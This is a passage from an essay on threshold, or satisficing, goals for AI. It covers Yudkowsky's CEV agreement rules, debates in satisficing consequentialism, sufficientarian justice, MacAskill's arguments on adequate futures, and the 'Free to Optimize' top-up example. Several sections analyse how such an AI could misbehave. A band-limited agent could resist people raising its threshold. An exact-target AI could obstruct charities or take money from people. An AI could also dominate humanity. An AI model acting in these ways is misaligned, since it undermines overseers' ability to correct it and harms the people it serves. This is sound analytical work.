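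One of the better arguments for a threshold is that everyone may be able to have enough at the same time, even when they cannot all have the best. The argument doesn't cover a committed sadist, whose central wish conflicts with other people having enough. Designers could leave such wishes out, or rely on extrapolation to remove them, as Yudkowsky does in his example of Fred's wish to kill Steve.

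One might also let each person's extrapolated wishes determine what that person gets, without combining them with anyone else's. Yudkowsky considers this acceptable as an eventual outcome but not as a starting point. Humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one, but separate individual processes could not rewrite the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

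His example is a six-month-old, whose mind may contain no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated each infant separately might therefore turn it into something other than a grown human being. He suggests that humankind might instead define a range of "satisficing initial mind states" and require any mind outside it to grow into it, much as a six-year-old has to reach eighteen before making certain decisions. This threshold would apply to the person whose preferences count, and someone would have to set it before asking whether those preferences are satisfied.

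### How much agreement CEV needs before it acts

CEV, the proposal to act on extrapolated human wishes where they agree, includes a threshold of its own. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are clear and predictable and strong disagreement does not offset them. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they care more strongly or have more settled reasons. Influence is whatever the AI then does to the world on the strength of that coherence. Several rules connect the two:

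- Preventing something needs less agreement than bringing something about. The narrower the range of futures the AI would rule out, the less agreement it needs.
- Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures needs more agreement, and the narrower the range, the more it needs.
- Disagreement counts for more than agreement, so it is easier to block an action than to win support for it.
- Uncertainty, self-contradiction and distance from people's present views weaken the case for acting much faster than they weaken the case for preventing something.
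- Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open and waits.

The rules about narrow ranges are consistent when viewed in terms of the share of possible futures the AI closes off. Preventing one particular engineered plague closes off a tiny share, while giving every country the same constitution closes off nearly all of them and so needs far more agreement, even if the constitution is good.

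Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may not justify making people today fill their lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

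These rules resemble satisficing in that the AI does not maximise the total satisfaction of everyone's wishes. If a new constitution would raise the total but too few people would agree to it, the AI leaves things as they are. But the threshold applies to agreement, not to how far the AI satisfies a wish once people agree on it. If nearly everyone would want an end to ageing, the rules don't require the AI to stop after adding twenty healthy years. They therefore make no allowance for a good-enough result on the matters where the AI acts. They mostly protect people's room for choice, by limiting the matters on which it acts.

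The paper's standard for the programmers is closer to ordinary satisficing. They need only a satisfactory method of extrapolation, which can then produce a better one. Different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final methods, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this, "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

Later in the same paper he doubts that programmers should fix the rules on influence in advance. He writes that he had confused describing a pleasant world run according to humanity's wishes with designing a process for finding out what humanity wants. The rules on influence belong to the description of the pleasant world. They are guesses that complicate the design and may be hard to remove once in place.

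Yudkowsky particularly worries about inertia. If any large change needs very wide agreement, so does replacing the programmers' first attempt with something much better. If a change needs 90 per cent agreement and only 85 per cent of humanity would, after full reflection, choose a better process, the worse one stays. Yudkowsky says he would accept compromise over the rules people live under but not over the rules for changing those rules, and he now thinks a strong enough agreement might have to be able to rewrite the whole process.

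The same difficulty affects any threshold for satisfied preferences. If a designer makes the threshold hard to change, it will be harder to tamper with but also harder to correct.

### Whether human preferences have limits

If people would always want more, no threshold would satisfy them. One economist argued in 2026 that humanity's extrapolated volition is to keep seeking more. He claims that people generally try to maximise control over their surroundings. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all this. He concludes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it would seek control over illness, death and as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible. As evidence, he cites the pursuit of wealth throughout history, population growth and the later pursuit of education, and the persistent hope of immortality.

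This argument does little to support having an AI maximise on humanity's behalf. The economist also thinks that people's volition includes a refusal to lose control, so even a bloodless takeover by a well-meaning AI might be dystopian. If an AI gathered the galaxy's resources for humanity, people would own more but might not control any more than before.

The evidence for unlimited wants is also weak. As the economist concedes, what we know about humanity's volition comes from goals that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone saving for retirement may want more money every year without wanting infinite money, and villagers beside a river want stronger flood defences until they are safe. People have always lived with scarcity and danger, so we know much more from history about what they do without security than about what they would want once they had it.

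Many ordinary wants have limits. People want enough food, warmth and sleep, and too much of any of them is unpleasant. Even an ideal future might be a huge set of states that people would find equally good, and they could move between these states as they changed jobs, made new friends and reorganised their societies. An AI serving such preferences would mainly have to keep the world within that set.

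MacAskill cautions that people often believe their lives would be nearly as good as possible if they had one more thing, but once they have it they notice what else is missing. Because of this hedonic treadmill, a future that looks like enough today might not look like enough to those living in it. Some experiences also seem far better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think he was probably exaggerating. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such reports suggest that lives could become much better, but they don't establish that people would be dissatisfied without the improvement.

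How much is enough seems to depend on the kind of preference. Wants about one's own comfort and safety usually have limits. A wish to be the world's best violinist has a limit too, but only one person can reach it, so no amount of resources would satisfy everyone who has that wish. Moral wishes about the whole universe may have no practical limit. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will want the next galaxy settled, while an environmentalist might want it left alone forever. A threshold can work well for people's own lives even if nobody can set one that satisfies all their hopes for the universe.

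### Whether it is permissible to do less good than one could

Moral philosophers have separately debated whether it is wrong to stop short of the best. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. In its usual form, an act is right only if no other available act would have better consequences. In 1984 Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, under which an act can be right if its consequences are good enough.

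In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager finds a poor family outside whose car has broken down. The manager gives them a free cabin for the night but does not look for the best one available. This seems perfectly decent. Slote also held that a person can reasonably turn down something that would make them better off, such as an afternoon snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are.

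Ordinary views about charity also suggest that morality allows less than the best. The essay *Satisficing* observes that giving half of one's income to relief work is obviously better than giving 5 per cent, yet common sense does not require anyone to give that much.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, constructs several versions of the view and argues that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose Chloe is at level 1, level 6 is good enough for her, and a charity is about to raise her to 9. A simple threshold permits someone to drive the charity away and then raise her to 6, because 6 is good enough, although doing nothing would have been better for Chloe and less trouble for everyone.

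Some satisficers reply that a person may choose a worse outcome only if the better one would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley argues that attempts to build this into the theory fail. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, thinks they can succeed if the theory limits how much a person can be required to sacrifice, rather than how good the outcome must be. An act A is then permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than A. This rules out driving the charity away, because leaving it alone takes no more effort and has a better result.

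Chappell measures the burden by willpower, not by cost. Deciding to give away a large part of one's savings takes a lot of willpower. Someone who had accidentally set up the same payment while sleepwalking, and had grown used to the idea in a dream, might find it much easier to let the payment go through. The second demand is therefore smaller, even though the amount of money is the same. A later critic objects that a limit on effort would still permit murder in many cases. For instance, an enraged person might need more willpower to hold back than the limit allows. Chappell tries to block such excuses by raising the limit for people who care too little about others.

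#### What the dispute means for an AI

The usual moral reason for satisficing does not easily apply to machines. People are allowed to do less than the best because doing the best would require too much sacrifice from them. An AI planning a health service gives up no money or free time, so unless it has interests of its own, it has no sacrifice to make. If no act burdens the AI, Chappell's rule requires it to do as much good as it can, which makes it a maximiser.

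Bradley's objection, by contrast, applies more directly to an AI than to a person. A person who believed in satisficing would be unlikely to drive away a charity for no reason. But an AI that is an expectation satisficer has no preference between Chloe's having 6 and her having 9, so its tie-breaking rule might select a plan that happens to obstruct the charity. An agent that loses utility for overshooting its target would be worse, because if its target for Chloe is 6 and it counts everything that happens to her, it has a reason to stop the charity.

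The band and the exact target therefore have a moral drawback that a simple threshold lacks. They help keep an AI from becoming a maximiser, but they can also lead it to work against people who improve the world without its help. Designers could reduce this problem by applying the upper limit only to what the AI contributes. They could also forbid it to leave anyone worse off than if it had done nothing. That rule would protect Chloe, but the AI would have to predict what would happen if it did nothing and refuse any plan that left even one person slightly worse off. The rule would forbid Plan B, for instance, if Ana were going to reach 7 on her own.

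Chappell's structure was designed for ethics, but it may also be useful to AI designers. If they limit risk instead of burden, the AI does the most good it can among plans with acceptable risk. It never prevents good for no reason, since preventing it is no safer than allowing it. But like SITAlign, it still maximises within the limit and remains exposed to errors in its proxy.

### Enough for each person as a view about justice

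A parallel dispute concerns how to divide things between people. In 1987 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the morally important thing is for each person to have enough, and that equality has no moral importance in itself. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units were divided equally, everyone would get four and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

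In Frankfurt's example, if an AI's goal is that everyone has enough, saving eight people scores the same as saving none, because neither meets the goal. Designers could instead have the AI maximise the number of people who have enough, and it would then save eight. But that rule neglects the worst off when helping them takes more resources. Suppose enough is 6 points, Ana and Ben each have 5.5, Chloe has 1, and the AI has one point left to give out. Under this rule, it would split the point between Ana and Ben, bringing both to 6, because giving it to Chloe would leave all three below 6.

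Frankfurt thought people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. They may still see that more money would improve their lives, but they don't regard getting it as important. This is a promising way to set a threshold for extrapolated preferences, because the threshold would depend on what people would be content with after reflection instead of on a number chosen by an expert. It is safe only if the AI cannot lower the threshold by changing people's minds. If making people content were easier than improving their lives, the AI would have the same incentive as Muehlhauser and Helm's brain-rewiring machine.

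In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims within the doctrine of sufficiency. The positive claim is that it matters that people have enough, and the negative claim is that once they do, some further questions about distribution, such as equality, no longer matter. Casal accepted the positive claim and argued against the negative one. If 6 is enough, and Ana and Ben each have 6 while Chloe has 60, it may still be unfair that Chloe has ten times as much.

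Putting a threshold in an AI's goal can easily build in the negative claim, that distribution above the threshold doesn't matter, without anyone having argued for it. If the threshold is 6 and the AI is indifferent above it, its tie-breaking rule will decide who gets the surplus, and might give all of it to whoever is nearest. Designers who accept only the positive claim, that everyone should have enough, could have the AI secure 6 for everyone and let people divide the surplus themselves, or have it use fairness to choose between plans that meet the threshold.

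### How much a merely adequate future might lose

MacAskill argues that even a very pleasant future could fall far short of the best one. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a disaster such as extinction or permanent loss of control, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the future after survival would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would gain 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the future after survival as good as possible would gain 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

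The argument depends mostly on the figure of 10 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend something like it by describing a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended, nature has recovered and hardly any animals suffer. They argue that such a world could still miss out on most of its potential value because of one unnoticed mistake, even though most people would call it more than enough. For example, its people might treat vast numbers of conscious digital beings as property, ban the most valuable experiences, or use up resources too early because they gave too little weight to later generations.

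Their explanation is that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors instead of a sum. Six factors with values of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021. For five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

This model has an uncomfortable consequence for an AI with several thresholds. Suppose it secures at least 0.8 for every factor and then stops.

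| Number of factors | Lowest possible value with 0.8 for each factor | Level needed for each factor to guarantee a value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

The more factors there are, the closer the AI has to come to the maximum on each, which brings back the pressure to maximise that a threshold is meant to relieve. If value were a sum or an average, 0.8 for each factor would guarantee 0.8 overall. People's preferences for their own lives probably include both patterns. Severe depression can spoil a life in which everything else goes well, but a dull job doesn't have to.

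#### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. A view is especially fussy if value keeps growing in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

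Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with an upper limit on value are fussy too, even though a limit might seem to make them easier to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity contributes so little of the total that each extra resource remains about as valuable as the last. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, but the view adds up good and bad things separately, then on one natural model, using just one resource in 10^22 for something bad keeps a future from being mostly great.

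A view may be easygoing if it sets a fairly low limit on humanity's contribution and lets good things make up for bad ones before applying that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this group of views is narrow and has serious problems. On such a view, a future with a million galaxies of bad things, balanced by enough galaxies of good ones, would be mostly great if it also contained a single happy solar system.

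Their argument is relevant to extrapolated preferences because, as MacAskill notes, someone who doubts that moral facts exist can read "the correct moral view" as what they themselves would prefer after ideal reflection. If most people's reflective preferences are fussy, an AI that stops at common-sense utopia stops far too soon by those people's own standards.

But it is far from certain that they would. A fussy view implies that one should prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any of many futures that seem wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who would still reject the gamble after long reflection values those futures at more than 0.6, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. People need not want a philosophically tidy theory of how much galaxies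 are worth, and an AI serving their preferences has no reason to give them one.

#### A floor without a ceiling

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about current AI systems in *Positive Alignment*, arguing that work on AI safety has built a "floor without ceiling". Developers specify what a model must not do, such as help to make a weapon or produce abuse, but say little about what an excellent model would be like. A model can pass every safety test and still flatter people, distract them or give them quick answers instead of helping them understand.

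They picture AI systems' possible behaviour as a landscape with several pits, one for each kind of failure. Safety work keeps a system out of the pits but can still leave it anywhere in a large "satisficing" region, where its behaviour is merely safe. They want developers to add positive goals that draw systems towards helping people flourish, and compare this with psychology's move from treating mental illness to studying what makes life go well. They also expect positive goals to prevent some harms that a growing list of prohibitions would miss.

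Their satisficing region differs from the one in the proposal to satisfy extrapolated preferences. An AI that let people go hungry might be "not unsafe" in their sense, but it would fall well below any sensible threshold for satisfied preferences. The complaint is therefore strong if the threshold requires only the absence of harm, but much weaker if it requires good lives for everybody.

Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that an AI pursuing flourishing could become paternalistic if it hid its own values, pushed people towards a few ways of living or treated wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise. They want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues for them. They contrast their approach with CEV because they do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge on one coherent endpoint. Yet they write of "maximizing human flourishing" in their abstract. They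 leave open how a developer would train a system to raise flourishing strongly without maximising some measure of it, and a ceiling on that measure would be as vulnerable to Goodhart's law as any other target.

### Stopping because it is right or stopping because it is safe

Someone can want an AI to stop once people's preferences are satisfied enough for two reasons. The moral reason is that nobody is obliged to give people more than enough. The precautionary reason is that the AI's proxy for human preferences is imperfect, and optimising it further might do harm. Someone who accepts the precautionary reason can agree that the best future would be much better than an adequate one, but doubt that an AI would reach it by trying.

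Most of the philosophical objections concern the moral reason for stopping. Casal objects to the idea that inequality stops mattering above a threshold, which a cautious designer need not believe. Human wants may have no limit, which undermines the claim that people will have enough but doesn't make a faulty proxy more accurate. A cautious designer also wouldn't want an AI to block a charity whose help is safe, so Bradley's objection becomes a warning about tie-breaking rules and upper limits. If the proxy and the predictions were perfect, only the moral reason would remain.

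MacAskill's argument affects the precaution because it implies that caution gives up more value. Suppose an adequate future is worth a, and a maximising AI has a probability p of producing a future worth 1 and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0. Maximising then has the higher expected value whenever p is greater than a. If an adequate future is worth 0.9, the AI would need a chance of success above 90%, but if it is worth only 0.1, a 20% chance would be enough. MacAskill does not recommend such gambles, and notes that it might be wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf even for a better expected result.

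The comparison changes if people can stop for a while and continue later. Suppose an adequate future is worth 0.1 and maximising now has an even chance of success, for an expected value of 0.5. If people instead stop, spend a century correcting the proxy and then go on with a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, even with a one in five chance that they never start again. People who could have had better lives during that century would miss out, but most of the future's value need not be lost.

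MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best future would be like, and that committing to one vision of it would be a great mistake. He hopes for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of disaster is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible and people make major decisions after careful reflection. An AI that brought the world to this state and then stopped would be satisficing, with its threshold set at a good position from which to choose a future.

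For this to work, people must be able to raise the threshold later. A plain satisficer should have no reason to resist a change from 6 to 8, because every outcome that meets the new threshold also meets the old one, unless aiming for 8 makes it more likely to end up below 6. An agent that aims for a band from 5 to 7 would have a reason to resist, because a successor that aimed for 8 would exceed its upper limit. The upper limit that makes an agent less likely to turn itself into a maximiser could therefore also make it less willing to let people ask for more.

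## How help can leave people with less control over their lives

In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots arrive in a town with a single purpose, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They work without pay and soon replace the police and the bank tellers. They also watch everyone closely and forbid anything dangerous. If people resist, the robots operate on their brains to make them happy under supervision. The main character ends the story sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

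In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky mentions the story as a case in which machines protect people's lives and spare them pain but disregard their liberty. He thought this was unlikely, because designers who are careless about an AI's goals would probably build one that killed everybody. An AI could also reduce people's control over their lives much more gently than the robots do, just by making sure people have enough.

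### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Free to Optimize* imagines a very powerful AI whose goal is for someone, say Ana, to have at least $1,000,000. The AI studies her mind and surroundings and predicts that she will earn $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. She then earns the rest, as she would have anyway.

Another AI gives Ana $1,000,000 outright and leaves. She again earns $999,750, so she ends up with $1,999,750. If her own earnings are e, the two policies give her a final wealth of

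Top-up: max(e, 1,000,000)

Flat gift: e + 1,000,000

The essay adds that an AI might give Ana $1,000,000 because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750. It would have given her more if it had expected her to earn less.

| Ana's earnings | Wealth with the top-up | Wealth with the flat gift | Wealth with the exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
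| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up, Ana's work makes no difference to her wealth unless she earns more than $1,000,000, whereas with the flat gift, every dollar she earns adds to her wealth. In Yudkowsky's words, the AI that makes the flat gift "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

The top-up and the flat gift both meet the threshold, since Ana has at least $1,000,000 either way. If the AI could have made her a billionaire, both policies leave it the same $999 million of slack. Slack in the AI's goal therefore doesn't guarantee Ana room for choice. Which policy she gets depends on how the AI breaks ties, and some rules that seem cautious would lead it to choose badly. For a million people in Ana's position, top-ups cost $250 million and flat gifts cost $1 trillion, so an AI that met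 its threshold with the least effort or expense would choose top-ups.

An exact target gives people even less control, because it makes the result the same whatever they do. If Ana earned $3 million and this put her wealth above the AI's target, the AI would have a reason to take money from her.

People can also have more or less room for choice. If the AI gives Ana $1,000,000 minus half of what she earns, she is still guaranteed at least $1,000,000, and each dollar she earns up to $2 million raises her final wealth by 50 cents. If she earns $999,750, she receives $500,125 from the AI and ends up with $1,499,875.

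### Whether the top-up takes anything from her

Yudkowsky presents two sides of the disagreement. One is that Ana made 99.975 per cent of the money herself and the AI hardly helped. The other is that her effort to steer her own future was an illusion, because the AI would have given her the whole $1,000,000 if it had foreseen that she would do nothing.

A defender of the contribution view can reply that the AI gave Ana $250 and left, so if she had then stopped working, she would have had only $250. This reply assumes that the gift is fixed, so her wealth is e + 250, where e is her earnings. On the dependence view, the gift varies with her earnings, so her wealth is max(e, 1,000,000). The first formula applies if Ana works less than the AI expected, and the second applies if the AI knows in advance that she will work less.

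The essay connects this to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers someone a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that the person would leave the open one. People who take just the closed box usually find the money there. They treat the prediction as varying with their decision, in line with the dependence view.

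Ana can see what she has lost without taking a position on Newcomb's problem, though. Suppose the AI makes no predictions, waits until she retires, and then makes up any shortfall. Her wealth is again max(e, 1,000,000), and this time stopping work would not have left her with $250. Her choices lose their effect because the AI compensates for them, and predicting them only lets it pay in advance.

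This fits with a more recent essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, which argues that people do not automatically lose agency over their actions when something else foresees, influences or even carries out those actions. An AI that makes the flat gift may know exactly how much Ana will earn, but every dollar she earns still adds to what she has.

One participant in the discussion of *Free to Optimize* defended the contribution view by asking how much money Ana would have made without the AI. That comparison is a good measure of how much the AI helped her, but not of how much it limited her. Another pointed out that even with the top-up, Ana can choose between two very different lives, one of work and one of idleness. She has that choice because the AI controls only her wealth. If it also guaranteed her a happy marriage, a successful career and the respect of her neighbours, much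 less of her life would depend on what she did.

#### Caring about how the AI decided

On the dependence view, Ana objects to the $250 if the AI calculated it to bring her up to $1,000,000, but would not object if $250 was all the AI had, even though the gift and the result are the same in both cases. A defender of the contribution view complains that this makes her very hard to help, because she cares about how the AI reached its decision as well as what it did.

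Yudkowsky replies that people sometimes do care how an outcome comes about. Someone who wants a cure for cancer may not mind who finds it or how, but she may care a great deal about how her own life came to go well. If she would rather not have an outside agent steer her life too precisely, an AI that serves her preferences has to respect that.

A commenter suggested a simpler version of Ana's objection, that she cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. An AI with only $250 would have given her the same amount whatever she earned, so with earnings of e her wealth would have been e + 250. This answers much of the complaint. An AI can announce its policy in advance, and people can compare what it gives to those who earn different amounts without examining its reasoning.

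### Help that people come to rely on

Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers in being helped by something much stronger. The help can be so powerful that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, as with the top-up. It can also seem so reliable that people no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength.

Human helpers rarely cut the link completely, because they cannot foresee or control much of another person's life. But some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong. A young person with a $100 million trust fund has little need to do anything, though there is still plenty they could do. Yudkowsky adds that some overhelped children do become strong.

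An AI can cause either problem without the other. If the top-up is secret, Ana works as hard as ever, but her work makes no difference to how much money she ends up with. If she knows she will receive the flat gift, each dollar she earns still adds to her total, but she may decide to earn only $400,000 and live on $1,400,000. A top-up she knows about causes both problems, because she has no financial reason to work unless she expects to earn more than $1,000,000.

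Yudkowsky rejects the idea of keeping people trying by lying about how reliable the help is, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do. He remarks that pretending there will be no rescue and then providing one did not work well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, though a superintelligence might lie more convincingly. He is also wary of altering people so that they do not relax when they expect help, and would try changing their surroundings first.

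In the discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone could have more fun in one of two situations even if their brain state was identical in both. Yudkowsky answered that, in his sense of "fun", they could, because they might be in love with a real partner in one case and a puppet without feelings in the other. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters will reject this and see nothing wrong with a secret top-up.

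People who do notice may be harmed in another way. *The Solved World*, an essay on life under a benevolent superintelligence, draws on research suggesting that people learn from experience to expect their actions to matter, and that this expectation weakens when their actions stop having consequences. The essay concedes that such studies fall well short of predicting what would happen to a whole civilisation.

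Yudkowsky saw a similar risk in handing moral questions over to an AI. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help", and his CEV paper suggests that it should not argue with people about what they would ultimately want, or even show them its reasoning. Otherwise, people might stop working out their own philosophies and ask the AI instead. The AI is supposed to get its answers by extrapolating how people would work things out for themselves, so it might eventually have nothing to extrapolate.

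### Stable rules and no further favours

*Free to Optimize* begins by explaining that courts follow earlier decisions to make the law predictable. People can sign contracts and make plans if they know how a court will rule, so the law gives them a steady background against which to improve their own lives. Yudkowsky had assumed that courts followed precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed foolish to him because later judges know more, and he was impressed to learn the real reason.

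Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could help in the same way. People would pray to anything that resembled a god, hoping for an exception in their own case. They know that gravity does not adapt to anyone's needs, so instead of praying for it to spare an aeroplane, they learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. The AI would therefore give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use, and then stop interfering. He offers this as a minimum standard that any other solution should match.

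The CEV paper also suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition should choose background rules for everyone, few enough to learn in a reasonable time, and leave the details of individual lives alone. These rules would be something like laws of nature. One current rule is that people grow old, become weaker and die. An AI could change that rule and leave people to decide what to do with the extra years. Like the paper's rules on influence, this proposal describes a pleasant world, and Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build it in from the start.

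The flat gift is a rule of this kind if everyone receives it. One commenter on the 2009 essay compared the choice to welfare payments, and strongly preferred fixed amounts with published conditions over having an official decide case by case how much money would be good for someone. Another suggested an unconditional income for everyone.

#### Whether people could understand the rules

A rule that is convenient for people may be very complicated to implement. To enforce even a short rule such as "nobody dies in a fall", something has to recognise people, falls and approaching death, and decide what to do about a stunt that someone intends to survive. A commenter argued that such rules might need an intelligence to run them. People would then live in a world controlled by an alien mind, even if it was a fairly friendly one.

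Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand the rules but not the process that produces them. They can often predict a judge's decision without knowing how the judge's brain works. He admitted that modern law does badly by this standard, and proposed a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read all the laws in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

Others doubted that law could be so short. When one participant claimed that a good tax code would fit on about a page, another replied that the US Earned Income Tax Credit alone takes several pages, and that someone has to define income. An AI making a top-up would have to decide what counts as Ana's earnings, including whether to count a boat that somebody gave her. The flat gift avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what she earned.

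#### Whether choosing the rules is choosing the result

If an AI can foresee what each set of rules will lead to, it chooses the result when it chooses the rules. If it wants Ana to end up with exactly $1,999,750, it can announce a flat gift of $1,000,000 and do nothing further. She lives under a simple and stable rule, but the AI picked that rule for its effect on her. One commenter wanted fundamental choices, rather than choices within a scheme that an AI had devised.

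This objection is strongest when an AI can make a separate rule for each person. If everyone gets the same gift, the AI can use it to set Ana's total or Ben's, but generally not both. Even with perfect foresight, an AI with 1,024 possible rulebooks for the whole world can choose between at most 1,024 futures, as many as it could produce by making one yes-or-no decision about each of ten people. Rules that are few and universal therefore limit the AI's control over individual lives, although it could still use them to settle large matters, such as whether most people live in cities.

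Two recent essays compare a superintelligence to physics, which governs everything people do without taking their decisions away from them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI can make non-coercion one of its aims, so that even a thoroughly optimised world could leave people to make their own decisions and live with the consequences. The comparison holds if the AI applies a few fixed rules, but not if it chooses what happens to each person, because gravity does not adjust to give anyone a particular life.

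#### Harm that the rules allow

Gravity makes flight possible, but it also kills people. An AI that, like gravity, never made exceptions would sometimes let someone die whom it could easily have saved. The law has the same weakness. One commenter complained that courts that follow precedent repeat their mistakes for the sake of consistency.

Better rules can prevent much of this harm. Another commenter proposed fixing the worst problems, such as illness, accidental death and asteroids, and then leaving people to enjoy themselves. If the AI cures everyone who has a certain disease, people can plan around that as they plan around gravity. *The Solved World* similarly distinguishes relieving suffering from optimising a whole life. A cure removes misery but still leaves people to find out whether a marriage will last or a career change was a mistake.

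But any set of rules short enough to learn will leave some harms uncovered. Each new exception saves someone but makes the rules harder to learn, and if exceptions depend on the AI's judgement of each case, people will again have a reason to appeal to it. How much avoidable harm is acceptable depends on its severity. Letting Ana lose her savings in a bad business preserves control over her life that she may value, but there is no such reason to let a toddler fall down a well.

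### Power that stays in the background

Unlike gravity, a rule that nobody grows old needs something powerful to maintain it, so the AI cannot simply leave. *The Solved World* compares people in such a world to a slave whose master is generous and never punishes her. She is still a slave because everything she has depends on his goodwill. The essay calls the parts of life that an AI deliberately leaves for people to manage "enclosures", because the AI has decided where they are and how difficult they should be.

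The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination makes this complaint more precise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains that an agent dominates people if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it never does so wrongfully. An independent central bank can avoid dominating people partly because legislators can change its mandate. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would achieve little if people could not exercise it in practice.

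The flat gift fails this test if the AI can take the money back at any time, even though every dollar Ana earns leaves her a dollar better off. No threshold or tie-breaking rule solves this, because the problem comes from the AI's power, not its goal.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) calls an autonomy right non-fungible if no change in goods alone can replace what it contributes to welfare. If such rights exist, an AI should not add goods and control into a single score and stop once that score reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 10, the AI could provide ten points of goods and leave people with no control.

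People accept less control in return for other things when they take a job or follow a doctor's advice, so at least some small losses of control can probably be compensated. The claim that nothing can make up for a loss is more plausible when people lose the power to withdraw. An employee can resign and a patient can find another doctor, but someone whose whole world runs on an AI's rules may have nowhere else to go.

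People could also run their own lives but have little say in anything larger. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects that AIs might give humanity a comfortable existence but only a tiny share of the universe's resources, which would stop people from ever growing to the level of the AIs in charge. In the discussion of *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, one participant could imagine a good future in which a single superintelligence enforces a few hard limits, especially against building rivals, and leaves people free within them. This participant found it strange to suppose that humans would still make the important decisions about economic policy and law.

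*All Watched Over* (2026) rejects the whole idea of AI as a loving parent. It discusses a possibility raised by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems could give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. What people received would then depend closely on their choices, but the AIs would decide which choices to reward. A strong link between choices and results is therefore not enough to put people in control.

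The essay argues that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence, and compares this to the checks and balances that let the United States survive presidents who were neither saints nor geniuses. It does not explain how to spread this power, and it accepts that the trend towards larger and more expensive systems encourages concentration instead.

Yudkowsky's CEV paper proposes a different way of keeping humanity in charge. As people become wiser, their actual decisions should move closer to their extrapolated wishes, until they can decide matters by voting directly. Until then, the AI relies on its own extrapolation of what they want. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers would make it. Ana would have a vote on the rules, although rules that people can vote to change are less predictable than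 gravity, and a majority might replace the flat gift with the top-up.

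## Making human agency part of the goal

An AI would have a reason to give Ana the flat gift instead of the top-up if its goal gave weight to human agency, meaning people's capacity to form aims and to affect what happens to them through their own choices.

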